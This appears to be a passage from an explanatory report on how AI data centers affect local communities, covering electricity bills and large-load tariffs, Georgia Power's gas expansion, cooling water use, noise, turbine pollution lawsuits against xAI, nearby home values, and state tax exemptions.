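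Wholesale prices can rise while average retail rates fall. Suppose a utility sells 100 units of electricity at an average cost of 12 cents per unit, and a data center needs 10 more.

- If those 10 units cost 9 cents each to supply, including new equipment, the average falls to about 11.7 cents.
- If they cost 15 cents each, the average rises to about 12.3 cents.

Watten and colleagues measured average retail rates, which include existing fixed costs. Kay and colleagues measured the marginal cost of power, meaning the cost of the last unit, and held the supply of power plants constant. They said fixed costs could rise or fall but did not estimate the effect. Because the two studies measured different things, both results can be correct for the same years.

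The period studied also matters. *AI for AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on electricity investment, points out that demand grew only modestly from 2019 to 2024 and that the grid had underused capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. The Dallas Fed model projects that wholesale prices in 2028 would be about 20% higher with a moderate build-out and 50% higher if developers build everything planned and run it at full capacity, which the bank's economists consider very unlikely. Because power costs make up roughly half of a retail bill, they assume that retail prices would rise by half as much, or 10% to 25%.

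The effect on bills also depends on the region. When utilities buy their power on the market, as many in PJM do, a rise in the market price reaches customers fairly directly. Customers of a utility that owns its plants mostly pay what those plants cost, so their bills depend more on what the utility builds. E3 noted that the Berkeley Lab's finding about growing demand did not hold in PJM.

In November 2026, Zhou, Xia and colleagues modeled how data centers would affect household power costs in Texas, where the governor has since paused new grid connections. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* assumes that developers complete all 371 projects announced in the state, 38.9 GW in total, by 2030. In the main case, household power costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $20 more a month for a home that uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours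 in a summer month. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission for the rest.

In the model, the increase is much smaller, at 0.92 cents, if companies can build gas plants next to the data centers. The main estimate ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather year, and it also depends on whether developers build what they have announced. With a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase is still 60% as large. The researchers present these figures as results of their assumptions, not as a forecast of actual bills.

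### Large-load tariffs

To prevent the extra $10 or $50 in the first example, most large-load tariffs combine a few terms:

- A minimum payment. The customer pays for most of the power capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use it. With an 80% minimum, a site that reserves 200 MW and uses 100 pays as if it needed 160.
- A contract length. The customer commits to those payments for a set number of years.
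- An exit fee. A customer that leaves early pays some or all of what it would have owed for the remaining years.

The utility may also want a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company, because a shell company with no assets can't pay an exit fee.

In the earlier example, the data centers were going to pay $120 million a year. With an 80% minimum, they would owe $96 million even if the computers sat idle. The gap would be $4 million, or $2 per household instead of $50. This protection ends when the contract does. If the contract lasts 15 years and the utility has built a gas plant that takes 40 years to pay off, other customers could be responsible for the last 25 years of payments.

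Kansas, Michigan and Delaware are among the states that have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts, according to Watten and colleagues. Seven technology companies signed a White House pledge on ratepayer protection in March 2026.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these tariffs has protected households. The main retail studies end in 2024, too early to judge most of the tariffs. Until a large customer leaves, it will also be unclear whether the exit fee is big enough and whether the utility can collect it.

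A well-written tariff can make a data center pay for its own substation, but the capacity auction can still raise everyone's bills through higher market prices. In the Texas model, leaving data centers out of the formula for dividing transmission costs raised the household increase from 1.64 to 1.87 cents, while the wholesale part of the increase stayed the same. PJM has proposed a separate backstop auction to cover its capacity shortage. It told federal regulators that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

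### Georgia Power's expansion

Georgia Power is a regulated utility that owns many of its plants. The Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) decides what the company may build and charge.

In 2022 Georgia Power expected to need 400 MW of new generation over seven years, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). The forecast rose to 6,600 MW by 2023 and 8,500 MW by 2025. In April 2024 the commission ordered the company to ensure that revenue from data centers would reduce residential bills.

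In July 2025, Georgia Power asked to add 9,885 MW, about 45% of the 22,000 MW it already had. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, about two-thirds would be gas and most of the rest would be batteries, some paired with renewable energy. Staff at the state utility commission first recommended approving about 3,000 MW and making the rest conditional on firm commitments from data centers, according to the environmental group NRDC. They worried that Georgia Power had not signed contracts with all the expected customers, so some of the new plants could have no one to pay for them.

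The staff then reached a settlement with the company for the full amount, and the commission approved it 5-0 on December 19, 2025. The Georgia PSC (2025) said the settlement would protect existing ratepayers from the cost of serving data centers. Under its terms, Georgia Power must cover the expected revenue if the customers don't arrive, and must put at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on residential bills when it proposes new rates in 2028.

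Bills could rise even if the company keeps its promise of downward pressure, as AJC (2025) pointed out. If other costs would have added $20 a month, the promised $8.50 reduction would leave the bill $11.50 higher. The commitment runs only through 2031, and shareholders must pay if the revenue falls short, according to GPB (2025). Three years at $8.50 a month comes to $306 per household, while the new gas plants will probably run for decades.

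Georgia Power's data center plan would cost customers $50 billion to $60 billion over the life of the plants and other resources, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed it (*PSC unanimously votes to approve Georgia Power’s data center plan*, 2025). That figure doesn't show how much households would pay, since data centers are customers too. There was reason to doubt the plan's forecast, because Georgia Power had lowered its own projections of data center demand in the weeks before regulators approved the plan (St. John, 2025, *Georgia’s Lame-Duck Utility Commission OKs Massive, Pricey Gas Buildout*). However, a company official testified that data centers had by then signed contracts for 7,900 MW.

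So far, the effect of data centers is hard to separate from that of the commission's other rate decisions. Commissioners allowed six Georgia Power rate increases in recent years before the company agreed to a three-year freeze in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In mid-2026 regulators and the company agreed on slightly lower near-term costs, but data center costs could still reach consumers later through provisions in the filings, according to *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last* (Krugman, 2026). In July, Georgia Power's chief executive argued in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* (Greene, 2026) that the state's protections work and customers should soon expect lower bills.

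The largest test may be OpenAI's planned $20 billion data center near Savannah, which would need about as much power as three nuclear reactors at Georgia Power's Plant Vogtle. In August 2026, the commission's staff approved the power contract and added ratepayer protections (Kann and Swartz, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*, 2026). Georgia Power said revenue from OpenAI and other large customers could save households about $15 a month from 2029 (WGAU, *Georgia Power says OpenAI deal could save customers about $15 a month*, 2026). Outsiders have little way to check that estimate because the contract was entirely redacted (Fortune, *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator*, 2026).

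Investors have already benefited from data centers, which helped drive the third-quarter profits of Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026). Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas* reported that the commission's Democrats will hold a majority from January 2027 and plan to challenge the gas expansion. The new commissioners can question plants that Georgia Power hasn't finished, but customers may still have to cover some of the money already spent on them.

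## Water, noise, air and land around a site

How a data center gets rid of its heat largely determines how much water it uses, and affects how much noise the neighbors hear.

### How the cooling works

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how a data center removes heat. Air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to a loop of water kept cold by a refrigeration machine called a chiller. Another loop then carries the heat outdoors, where most of the water loss happens.

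In a cooling tower, pumps spray warm water down through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat away. The operator has to replace that water, and also drains some of the rest so that minerals don't build up. A dry cooler blows outdoor air across sealed pipes, like a car radiator. It loses almost no water but generally uses more electricity.

The phrase "closed loop" causes a lot of confusion because it may describe only the pipes inside the building, while the equipment outside still evaporates water. Meta's campus in Indiana has a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system but will still need 8 million gallons of water a day at full size, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) gives the same figure for what appears to be the same campus and explains that it applies to the hottest days. The useful question at a hearing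 is therefore how much water the outdoor equipment uses in hot weather.

Companies have a reason to evaporate water for cooling, because in summer it commonly cuts the peak power needed by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. Using dry cooling to save water can therefore add to the load on the grid on the hottest afternoons.

### Working out the gallons

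The standard measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Take 1.8, a figure often used as an industry average, and a site with 200 MW of computing running all day:

- 200,000 kilowatts × 24 hours = 4.8 million kilowatt-hours
- 4.8 million × 1.8 liters ≈ 8.6 million liters, or 2.3 million US gallons

That is about as much as 16,500 American homes use indoors, at the 138 gallons a day that Masanet assumes.

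A hybrid system uses dry cooling when the weather allows and evaporates water when it doesn't. In a 24-month trial by NREL, a US government energy laboratory, one such system cut WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without using more energy. At 0.70, the example site needs about 0.9 million gallons a day. With fully dry cooling, it needs almost no water after the chilled-water loop is first filled. Masanet cites a rule of thumb of 3 to 10 gallons per ton of cooling capacity for that fill, or roughly 225,000 to 750,000 gallons for a site this size. The high figure is a third of what the site would use in a day with evaporative cooling.

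Power plants also evaporate water. Those in Georgia consume an average of 370 gallons per megawatt-hour, according to research cited in The Current's *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* (2026). The table applies that average to the 200 MW example, assuming that cooling and other overhead add 20% to the computers' electricity use, or 30% with dry cooling.

| Cooling | On site, million gallons a day | At power plants | Total |
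|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative (WUE 1.8) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid (WUE 0.70) | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Dry | About 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If all the power came from efficient gas plants, which use 198 gallons per megawatt-hour, the power plant figures would fall by almost half.

*Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) warns that on-site water use alone can't show a data center's impact, and several engineers made the same point to The Current. They are right, but the amount of water use shifted to power plants is small in this example. Dry cooling would have to increase electricity use by about 6,200 megawatt-hours a day, more than the computers use, to cancel out the water it saves. Dry cooling may also come to need less energy. Masanet explains that if new AI chips can be cooled with liquid at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air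 reaches about 40°C (104°F).

### A small share of a state, a large share of a town

The evaporative site would use about 2,560 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot, the unit western states use for water, is about 326,000 gallons). In Arizona, an acre of alfalfa takes around 6 acre-feet a year and an 18-hole golf course around 450, so the site would use about as much water as 430 acres of alfalfa or six golf courses. Arizona as a whole uses about 7 million acre-feet a year, more than two-thirds of it for farming and about a fifth in cities, so the site's share would be under 0.04%. The site's actual use could be higher, since evaporative cooling uses more water in hot weather.

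National totals for water use are less certain. Masanet showed that common differences in method can change an estimate for US data centers about 24-fold. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers account for evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which they may count as 84 liters per kilowatt-hour or about 4.

But a national total doesn't show the strain on a local water system. If a town's treatment plant can produce 5 million gallons a day, the example site would take almost half of it, and more in a heat wave, when everyone else is also using more. The town has to build pipes and pumps for that peak. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that data center growth led to sustained increases in the water that public systems withdraw. Worry about local supply prompted the moratorium in Independence County, Arkansas, and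 disputes in Spain, Chile and Uruguay.

Metered water use for single sites is hard to find because many large operators don't disclose it, so residents mostly have to judge projections. OpenAI plans a data center near Savannah, in Effingham County, Georgia. Asked on a form whether the water supply was sufficient, the county's senior planner wrote "no clue," then entered 30,000 gallons a day about a week later, The Current reported. That figure covers sinks, restrooms, kitchens and cleaning, but not the first fill of the cooling system, which the county manager guessed might take 25 million gallons.

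Kelly Sanders, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, calculated for The Current that the power plants supplying the site would consume 11 million to 22 million gallons of water a day, hundreds of times the on-site figure. Her estimate assumes OpenAI builds all 3.2 GW and runs it at 80% of capacity. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says the power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032.

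OpenAI plans to use dry cooling at the Effingham site. Akanksha Menon, who directs a water and energy lab at Georgia Tech, told The Current that dry coolers may not manage the full heat load on a hot summer day, and that the site might then have to evaporate some water or run chillers. Effingham seldom reaches 40°C, so whether dry coolers are enough depends on how warm the cooling liquid can be. OpenAI said it had no specific maximum outdoor temperature yet.

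Fears for the local aquifer have less support than fears for the river, because the state doesn't allow new withdrawals from the Floridan aquifer in that part of the county. The Savannah River has no such protection from the combined demand of many projects. Developers plan 12 of them in its basin, including six hyperscale sites with energy needs rivaling New York City's, according to *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026). Power plants that draw on the river will supply the electricity. Water officials in metro Atlanta have discussed both cooling types, according to *Georgia officials discuss water use amid data center growth* (Ritchie, 2026). Water that evaporates there does not reach the communities downstream.

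### Noise

A data center's fans and chillers can run day and night. Backup generators are louder, but they normally run only for tests and outages. Dry cooling saves water but may make the noise worse because it relies on big fans.

Each increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. Outdoors, the level from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A machine that produces 60 decibels at 100 meters would produce about 42 at 800 meters. That is quiet for a city street but noticeable on a rural night, especially if the sound is constant.

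Low hums carry further than high-pitched sounds because air absorbs less of them. Walls and windows also block less of a low hum. Its sound waves are long, about 3.4 meters at 100 hertz, so they bend around barriers.

Many local noise limits are set in A-weighted decibels, which discount low tones because human ears are less sensitive to them, so the limits may miss a data center's hum. At 63 hertz the discount is 26 decibels, so a 60-decibel hum counts as 34. Many meters also have a C-weighted setting that discounts low tones far less, but an ordinance has to require its use. The BL:UF's *The Noise Coming Off Data Centers Might Be Making Neighbors Sick* therefore goes too far in claiming that the meters cities use can't detect the noise at all.

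There is good evidence that data center noise disturbs some neighbors, but much weaker evidence that it makes them ill. Virginia's legislative auditors found that persistent noise had created problems at some sites near homes, according to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). Residents in The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026) say a constant low-frequency vibration is ruining their health and homes, and others report headaches, nausea and insomnia. The BL:UF calls it an open question whether the sound causes these symptoms. *Is data center noise a health hazard?*, from the advocacy group Quiet Communities, says "It can be." Public decibel readings from operating sites seem to be scarce, which makes it hard to compare complaints with exposure.

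Distance, larger and slower fans, and enclosures around the machinery do the most to reduce noise. Companies can also fix some sites after they open. Amazon addressed a noise problem near the Great Oak subdivision in Prince William County, Virginia, according to FXBG Advance's *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers*, though the county was still considering stricter noise rules. Marana, Arizona, has set noise limits.

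### Generators and gas turbines

Backup generators usually burn diesel, which produces soot and nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. A 200 MW site would need 67 generators of 3 MW each to back up the computers alone. Federal rules generally allow emergency engines to run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit in an emergency. The generators therefore add little pollution for most of the year. The risk comes from many engines running at once, during a long outage or a badly planned test. Exhaust filters, staggered tests and batteries reduce that risk.

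Gas turbines that supply a site's everyday power are a bigger concern because they may run around the clock. In the Texas study, gas plants built next to data centers kept household power costs lower. However, plants built there also release their exhaust close to the data centers' neighbors.

The best-known dispute involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which ran turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Air tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, which forms from nitrogen oxides downwind of the source.

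xAI then installed more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for a data center project called Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its Mississippi conference sued on April 14, 2026. They allege that the company built and operated 27 turbines without the required air permits or the best available pollution controls, according to Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*.

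On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi on constitutional grounds. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such lawsuits a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reports that Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss less than two weeks later. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling removes one of xAI's main arguments, but the court has not decided whether the company broke the law.

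The Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged annual emissions in its headline as more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Such figures usually describe potential emissions rather than measured air pollution. Simon (2026) published thermal images of the site's turbines in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, for the news outlet Floodlight. Thermal images can show that a turbine is running, but they don't measure the pollution that people nearby breathe.

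Residents have good reason to fear that a company will start its turbines before regulators have reviewed them, because that happened in Memphis. It is much less clear how much the turbines have harmed anyone's health. Using grid power avoids the local exhaust, and where a site needs turbines, catalytic controls can remove most of the nitrogen oxides.

### Land and house prices

OpenAI's Effingham site covers 1,400 acres, more than two square miles, according to *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*, from Senator Warnock's office. A project this size can replace woods or fields. Clearing land for buildings and pavement also tends to increase storm runoff, because these surfaces don't absorb rain. Developers can limit the damage by keeping wooded buffers, building retention ponds or choosing land that industry has already used.

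The effect of data centers on nearby home values is harder to establish. The strongest evidence that they lower values comes from *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values* (Schlauch and Greenhill, 2026), which compares home sales near newly announced large data centers with sales in similar areas near data centers that companies announced later. This comparison helps account for the fact that developers don't choose sites at random. In the five years after an announcement, prices fell by an average of 7.2% within one mile, or $28,800 on a $400,000 house, and by 3% within three miles. The declines were larger near hyperscale sites.

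A Princeton thesis on Virginia and Texas, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), found a smaller effect. Homes within 1.5 miles of mid-size and large data centers lost about 1.3% to 1.8% of their value compared with homes 5 to 10 miles away, while small facilities had no detectable effect. Rents near the larger sites fell by a similar amount, which suggests people found the area less pleasant to live in.

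Other studies found no drop in home values near data centers. Realtor.com, an online real estate company, compared 43 ZIP codes that gained a large data center between 2019 and 2025 with similar ones and found no notable difference in home values, according to RISMedia. A 1% bump in sale prices in the first year evened out by the second, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* In Northern Virginia, homes closer to data centers sold for more, according to the Schar School of Policy and Government's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025). An Indiana study of homes within 1.5 miles of four data centers also found no significant difference, according to Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*, but the study was part of the evaluation of a proposed project.

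Some of the disagreement about house prices comes from measuring them over different distances. If prices fall 7.2% within a mile of a data center, but only a tenth of a ZIP code's homes are that close, the ZIP code's average falls by 0.7%. Alvarez and colleagues found that data centers raised house prices across whole counties, probably because they brought jobs and business, but the nearest homes could still have lost value.

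Schlauch and Greenhill found that before 2021 prices reacted mainly when a data center began operating, but for more recent projects nearly the whole drop came at the announcement. Liu measured the effect of completion, and Realtor.com's yearly figures start from construction or opening, so both could miss an earlier drop.

The Northern Virginia study compares homes sold in 2023 and adjusts for property and location, but data centers and expensive houses may still both cluster in places with good roads and a strong economy. Prices in Great Oak rose 18% in the year to June 2025 despite the noise dispute, but without a comparison to similar neighborhoods, it is unclear whether the dispute slowed the increase.

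On balance, people who live within about a mile of a proposed hyperscale site have reason to worry about their home's value, and people several miles away have much less reason. Realtor.com's chief economist, Danielle Hale, cautioned that the next facilities will be bigger and more remote than those in the company's study. Fewer homes should therefore be within a mile of them, and a wide setback inside the property line would reduce that number further.

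## Jobs, tax revenue and tax breaks

The people who live closest to a data center put up with most of the noise and any loss in home values, while the taxes it pays can benefit a whole county. Officials who vote for a project often do so because of that money.

### The case for hosting one

Supporters see a data center as close to an ideal taxpayer because the county can spend the surplus tax revenue on schools or use it to cut everyone else's taxes. A data center can contain more than a billion dollars' worth of taxable equipment, yet it may have fewer than 50 employees per building, so it adds almost nothing to school enrollment or rush-hour traffic. By comparison, 1,000 new houses would bring hundreds of children to educate and a lot of cars.

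Louisa County, Virginia, has already cut a tax rate, largely thanks to early revenue from data centers still under construction, according to Cville Right Now. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) reports that Mayor Fleeta Baggett of Covington, Georgia, sees a chance to end city property taxes for homeowners because of a future Amazon data center, though the city council and the legislature would both have to agree. In Kentucky, where most counties add a 3% school tax to energy bills, a 650 MW data center could more than double funding per student in one of the state's smallest school districts, tax attorney Mark Sommer told *Multistate Monitor*.

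Landowners and builders also gain. Data center operators in Virginia reported spending $1.4 billion on land and existing buildings in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). A site can employ up to 1,500 people during construction, according to a Fredericksburg Free Press report on a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. In Georgia, a typical data center construction job paid about $78,000 in 2025, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state auditor.

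### Loudoun County

Supporters' best example is Loudoun County, in northern Virginia. When presenting the fiscal 2026 budget, the county administrator said data centers generate 38% of the county's general fund revenue (Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*). They paid $733 million in property taxes in 2024, a third of the county's total, according to a supporters' handout (the Minnesota House of Representatives' *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*). That is about $1,700 for each of the county's roughly 440,000 residents.

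Much of the tax revenue from data centers comes from a tax on business equipment. Loudoun County, Virginia, charges $4.15 per $100 of assessed value on equipment but only $0.805 on real estate. The annual tax is therefore $41,500 on servers assessed at $1 million and $8,050 on a house assessed at the same amount.

Residents have seen some of the benefit. For fiscal 2027, Loudoun County kept its real estate tax rate the same and lowered its vehicle tax rate, which will drop again in 2027, as Blue Ridge Leader reported. But the average homeowner's tax bill will rise by about $141 because homes are worth more. The county has also used its revenue to grow, with spending by its departments rising an average of 10% a year from fiscal 2023 to 2027, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026).

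The same overview warns of "extreme imbalances" in the tax base, with data centers making up 71% of business property. If data center revenue fell by a quarter, the county would lose about 9.5% of its general fund. The county set up a reserve against that risk in 2023, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). A county with a single campus would get much less money than Loudoun and would depend on one company's decisions.

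### What one project pays in Georgia

Secrecy makes single tax deals hard to study, but Justice and Shepherd obtained data on four large projects in metro Atlanta. To avoid revealing any one company's figures, they combined them into a "representative" complex of three buildings worth $2.28 billion. Georgia taxes property on 40% of its market value, and the average local rate was 3.68%:

- $2.28 billion × 40% × 3.68% ≈ $33.6 million a year

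Local governments waive some of this tax through abatements, reductions they grant to attract a project. Georgia also exempts data center equipment from sales tax. Justice and Shepherd did not calculate the sales tax on this complex, but applying the state's 4% rate gives a fair estimate.

| Representative complex | Amount |
|---|---|
| Land | $26.1 million |
| Buildings | $451.7 million |
| Servers and electrical equipment | $1.81 billion |
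| Property tax due each year | $33.6 million |
| Property tax abated each year | $5.9 million |
| Property tax collected each year | $27.8 million |
| State sales tax forgone on the first equipment | About $72 million |

The total subsidy is larger, because the exemption also covers local sales taxes and some building materials.

To qualify for the exemption in a county of more than 50,000 people, a company must create at least 25 jobs that pay at least 110% of the county's average wage. In counties with fewer than 30,000 people, the minimum is five jobs. The example complex would have 150 workers, 50 in each of its three buildings. Over five years, the state sales tax break and the abatements would total about $102 million, or $680,000 per permanent job. If the complex created only the required 25 jobs, the total would be about $4 million per job.

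Tax breaks per job are just as high in other states. According to *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026), urban data centers in Washington State saved $42.4 million in sales tax and reported adding 53 family-wage jobs. That is $800,000 per job. Virginia's exemption was worth $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, or $1.2 million for each of the 1,610 new jobs that operators reported that year.

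The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the study, gives a cost of only $42,646 per job. It counts temporary construction jobs, jobs at suppliers, and jobs at businesses where workers spend their wages. The first version also credited the exemption with every data center job in the state. A revision cut the numbers by 70%, WSB-TV reported.

Cost per job understates the local benefit of a data center, which is mainly tax revenue. In this example, local governments would collect $139 million over the same five years if the property kept its value. The state bears most of the cost of the tax breaks while the county receives most of the tax revenue, which helps explain why a county may welcome a project that is a bad deal for the state.

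But the property loses value. Servers and other equipment account for about $26.6 million of the $33.6 million tax bill, and companies typically replace them every three to five years. If the equipment's taxable value starts at full price and falls by a fifth of that price each year, local governments collect about $95 million over five years instead of $139 million. New servers restore the tax base, so the revenue depends on the company buying more. It also depends on accurate appraisals, and critics have accused Fulton County of undervaluing data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

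### Who gets the construction jobs

Construction employs many more people than operations do. Justice and Shepherd estimate that in 2025, Georgia had about 15,800 workers building data centers and fewer than 1,900 running them.

Nationally, Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centers have risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the broader trend in construction (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank's June estimate was 212,000. Lichtenberg points out that the figure isn't a headcount and that the work ends when the building is finished. The effect is still large while hiring is weak. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, while specialty contractors for nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs.

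Many of these jobs may go to people from outside the county. Much of the extra hiring is for specialists such as electrical and air-conditioning contractors, according to Goldman Sachs, and a small county has few of them. At the national average, a county of 30,000 people would have roughly 1,000 construction workers in all, most of them already busy, and a big site can need 1,500 at once. The peak lasts months, too short a time to train a new electrician, so contractors tend to bring in crews who move from site to site.

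A national shortage of construction workers makes this more likely. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, estimated in 2025 that the country was short nearly half a million of them (Fortune (2026)). Traveling crews spend money on food and lodging, and a region with successive projects can offer local people a career in the trades. But a county that wants its own residents hired should get a commitment to local hiring and training before it approves the project.

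### Whether the data centers would have come anyway

A state loses sales tax revenue by exempting a data center only if the company would have come anyway, in which case the state loses the full amount. The value of an exemption therefore depends on the share of projects that came because of it, which auditors call the "but for" share.

Justice and Shepherd put Georgia's share at 30%. They tracked data center activity across the states over time, adjusting for electricity prices, wages and the supply of labor. Their method also removes differences between states that don't change, such as geography. In fiscal 2025, Georgia's exemption cost $474 million in state revenue on paper, and the data centers it attracted brought in about $42 million in other state taxes. At that rate, all of Georgia's data center activity would bring in about $138 million. This makes it possible to test other shares:

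- At 30%, the state really loses 70% of the $474 million, or $332 million, and gains $42 million. It is $290 million worse off.
- At 90%, it really loses $47 million and gains $125 million. It is about $77 million better off.

The state budget breaks even at about 77%. Justice and Shepherd count the whole $474 million as a loss, so they estimate a higher net cost of $433 million. None of these figures include local property tax.

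The Virginia Department of Taxation assumed a share of 90%. It compared the exemption's value in fiscal 2024 and 2025 with five years of state and local taxes from each year's investments and jobs. It concluded that Virginia and its local governments would have been about $1.25 billion worse off without the exemption. With Georgia's 30% in the same formula, they would have been about $3.9 billion better off without it. The break-even share is about 75%. Local governments receive about two-thirds of the revenue in the Virginia analysis. The analysis relies on figures that companies reported and leaves out any local incentives.

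Virginia's 90% estimate comes from a 2019 JLARC study, written before the AI boom. Georgia's first audit, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Summary* (2023), also used 90%, but it took the figure from JLARC, so it isn't an independent estimate. News-Press NOW reported that data center representatives in JLARC's later study unanimously said losing the exemption would hurt Virginia, but they had a financial interest in keeping it.

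The 30% estimate is probably closer to the truth for Georgia because it uses much better data. Justice and Shepherd also note that companies usually consider incentives after narrowing their list of sites by electricity cost, infrastructure and the risk of natural disasters. However, their result comes from a single statistical model, with employment partly estimated from building size. Incentives can also matter a great deal at the end of a search. In 2009, Apple was leaning toward Virginia for a data center but chose North Carolina after the state passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades.

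Supporters can also point to gains in the wider economy. Justice and Shepherd project that each dollar of forgone revenue from 2018 to 2030 will add $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. But most of Georgia's gain comes from construction, so it would shrink quickly if companies stopped building. In Virginia, JLARC ranked the exemption second among the state's incentives, according to Cardinal News (2026).

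### States that have ended or narrowed their exemptions

Of the 38 states with data center tax incentives, 28 considered reducing or ending them in 2026 (Georgia CEO, *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives*, 2026). One reason is that the exemptions have cost far more than legislators expected. In 2023, Texas predicted that its exemption would cost about $130 million in 2025. The latest estimate is more than $1 billion, and the program will soon be the most expensive of its kind in the country (Cobler and Mahajan, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, 2026). Ohio expected to lose $136 million and lost $1.6 billion (TechRadar, *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*). Uncapped exemptions cost more as companies buy more servers, and AI servers are expensive.

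More than ten states had paused or canceled exemptions by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by McGeever (2026), in *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*. The changes vary a lot:

- Maine excluded data centers that open on or after August 1, 2026, from certain incentives, including its tax exemption for business equipment.
- Washington ended its exemptions for replacement servers and for refurbished urban data centers. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the last one, for new data centers, according to Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*.
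- Arizona's budget freezes its exemption through 2029, as Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reported.
- The governors of Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused new exemptions or applications. Nebraska's governor ended data centers' access to the state's main incentive program.
- Minnesota began taxing data centers' electricity in 2025 but extended its equipment exemption to 35 years, according to VATupdate (2025).
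- Florida limited its exemption in 2025 to data centers of at least 100 MW, which favors the kind of project that residents most often oppose.

Pennsylvania's House voted in June 2026 to revoke the state's tax exemption for data centers, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025.

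The National Taxpayers Union argues that exempting equipment is normal tax policy, not a subsidy. The usual reasoning is that a sales tax should apply to what consumers buy, since also taxing a company's tools taxes the same product twice. This is a good argument for exempting all businesses' equipment, but a weaker one for an exemption that only data centers can use. Ending the exemptions could raise equipment costs by 7% or more, according to TechRadar. A company could avoid that by moving to another state, but it has fewer places to go as more states end their exemptions.

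In Virginia, a dispute over the tax exemption for data centers held up the state budget for months. Lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, according to WTOP (2026). A 200 MW site running at full power would owe about $19 million a year. The tax lasts only for the two-year budget. It can raise at most $600 million a year (Miami Herald), less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. A legislative panel will review the exemption, which is likely to be a major issue again in 2027, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies.

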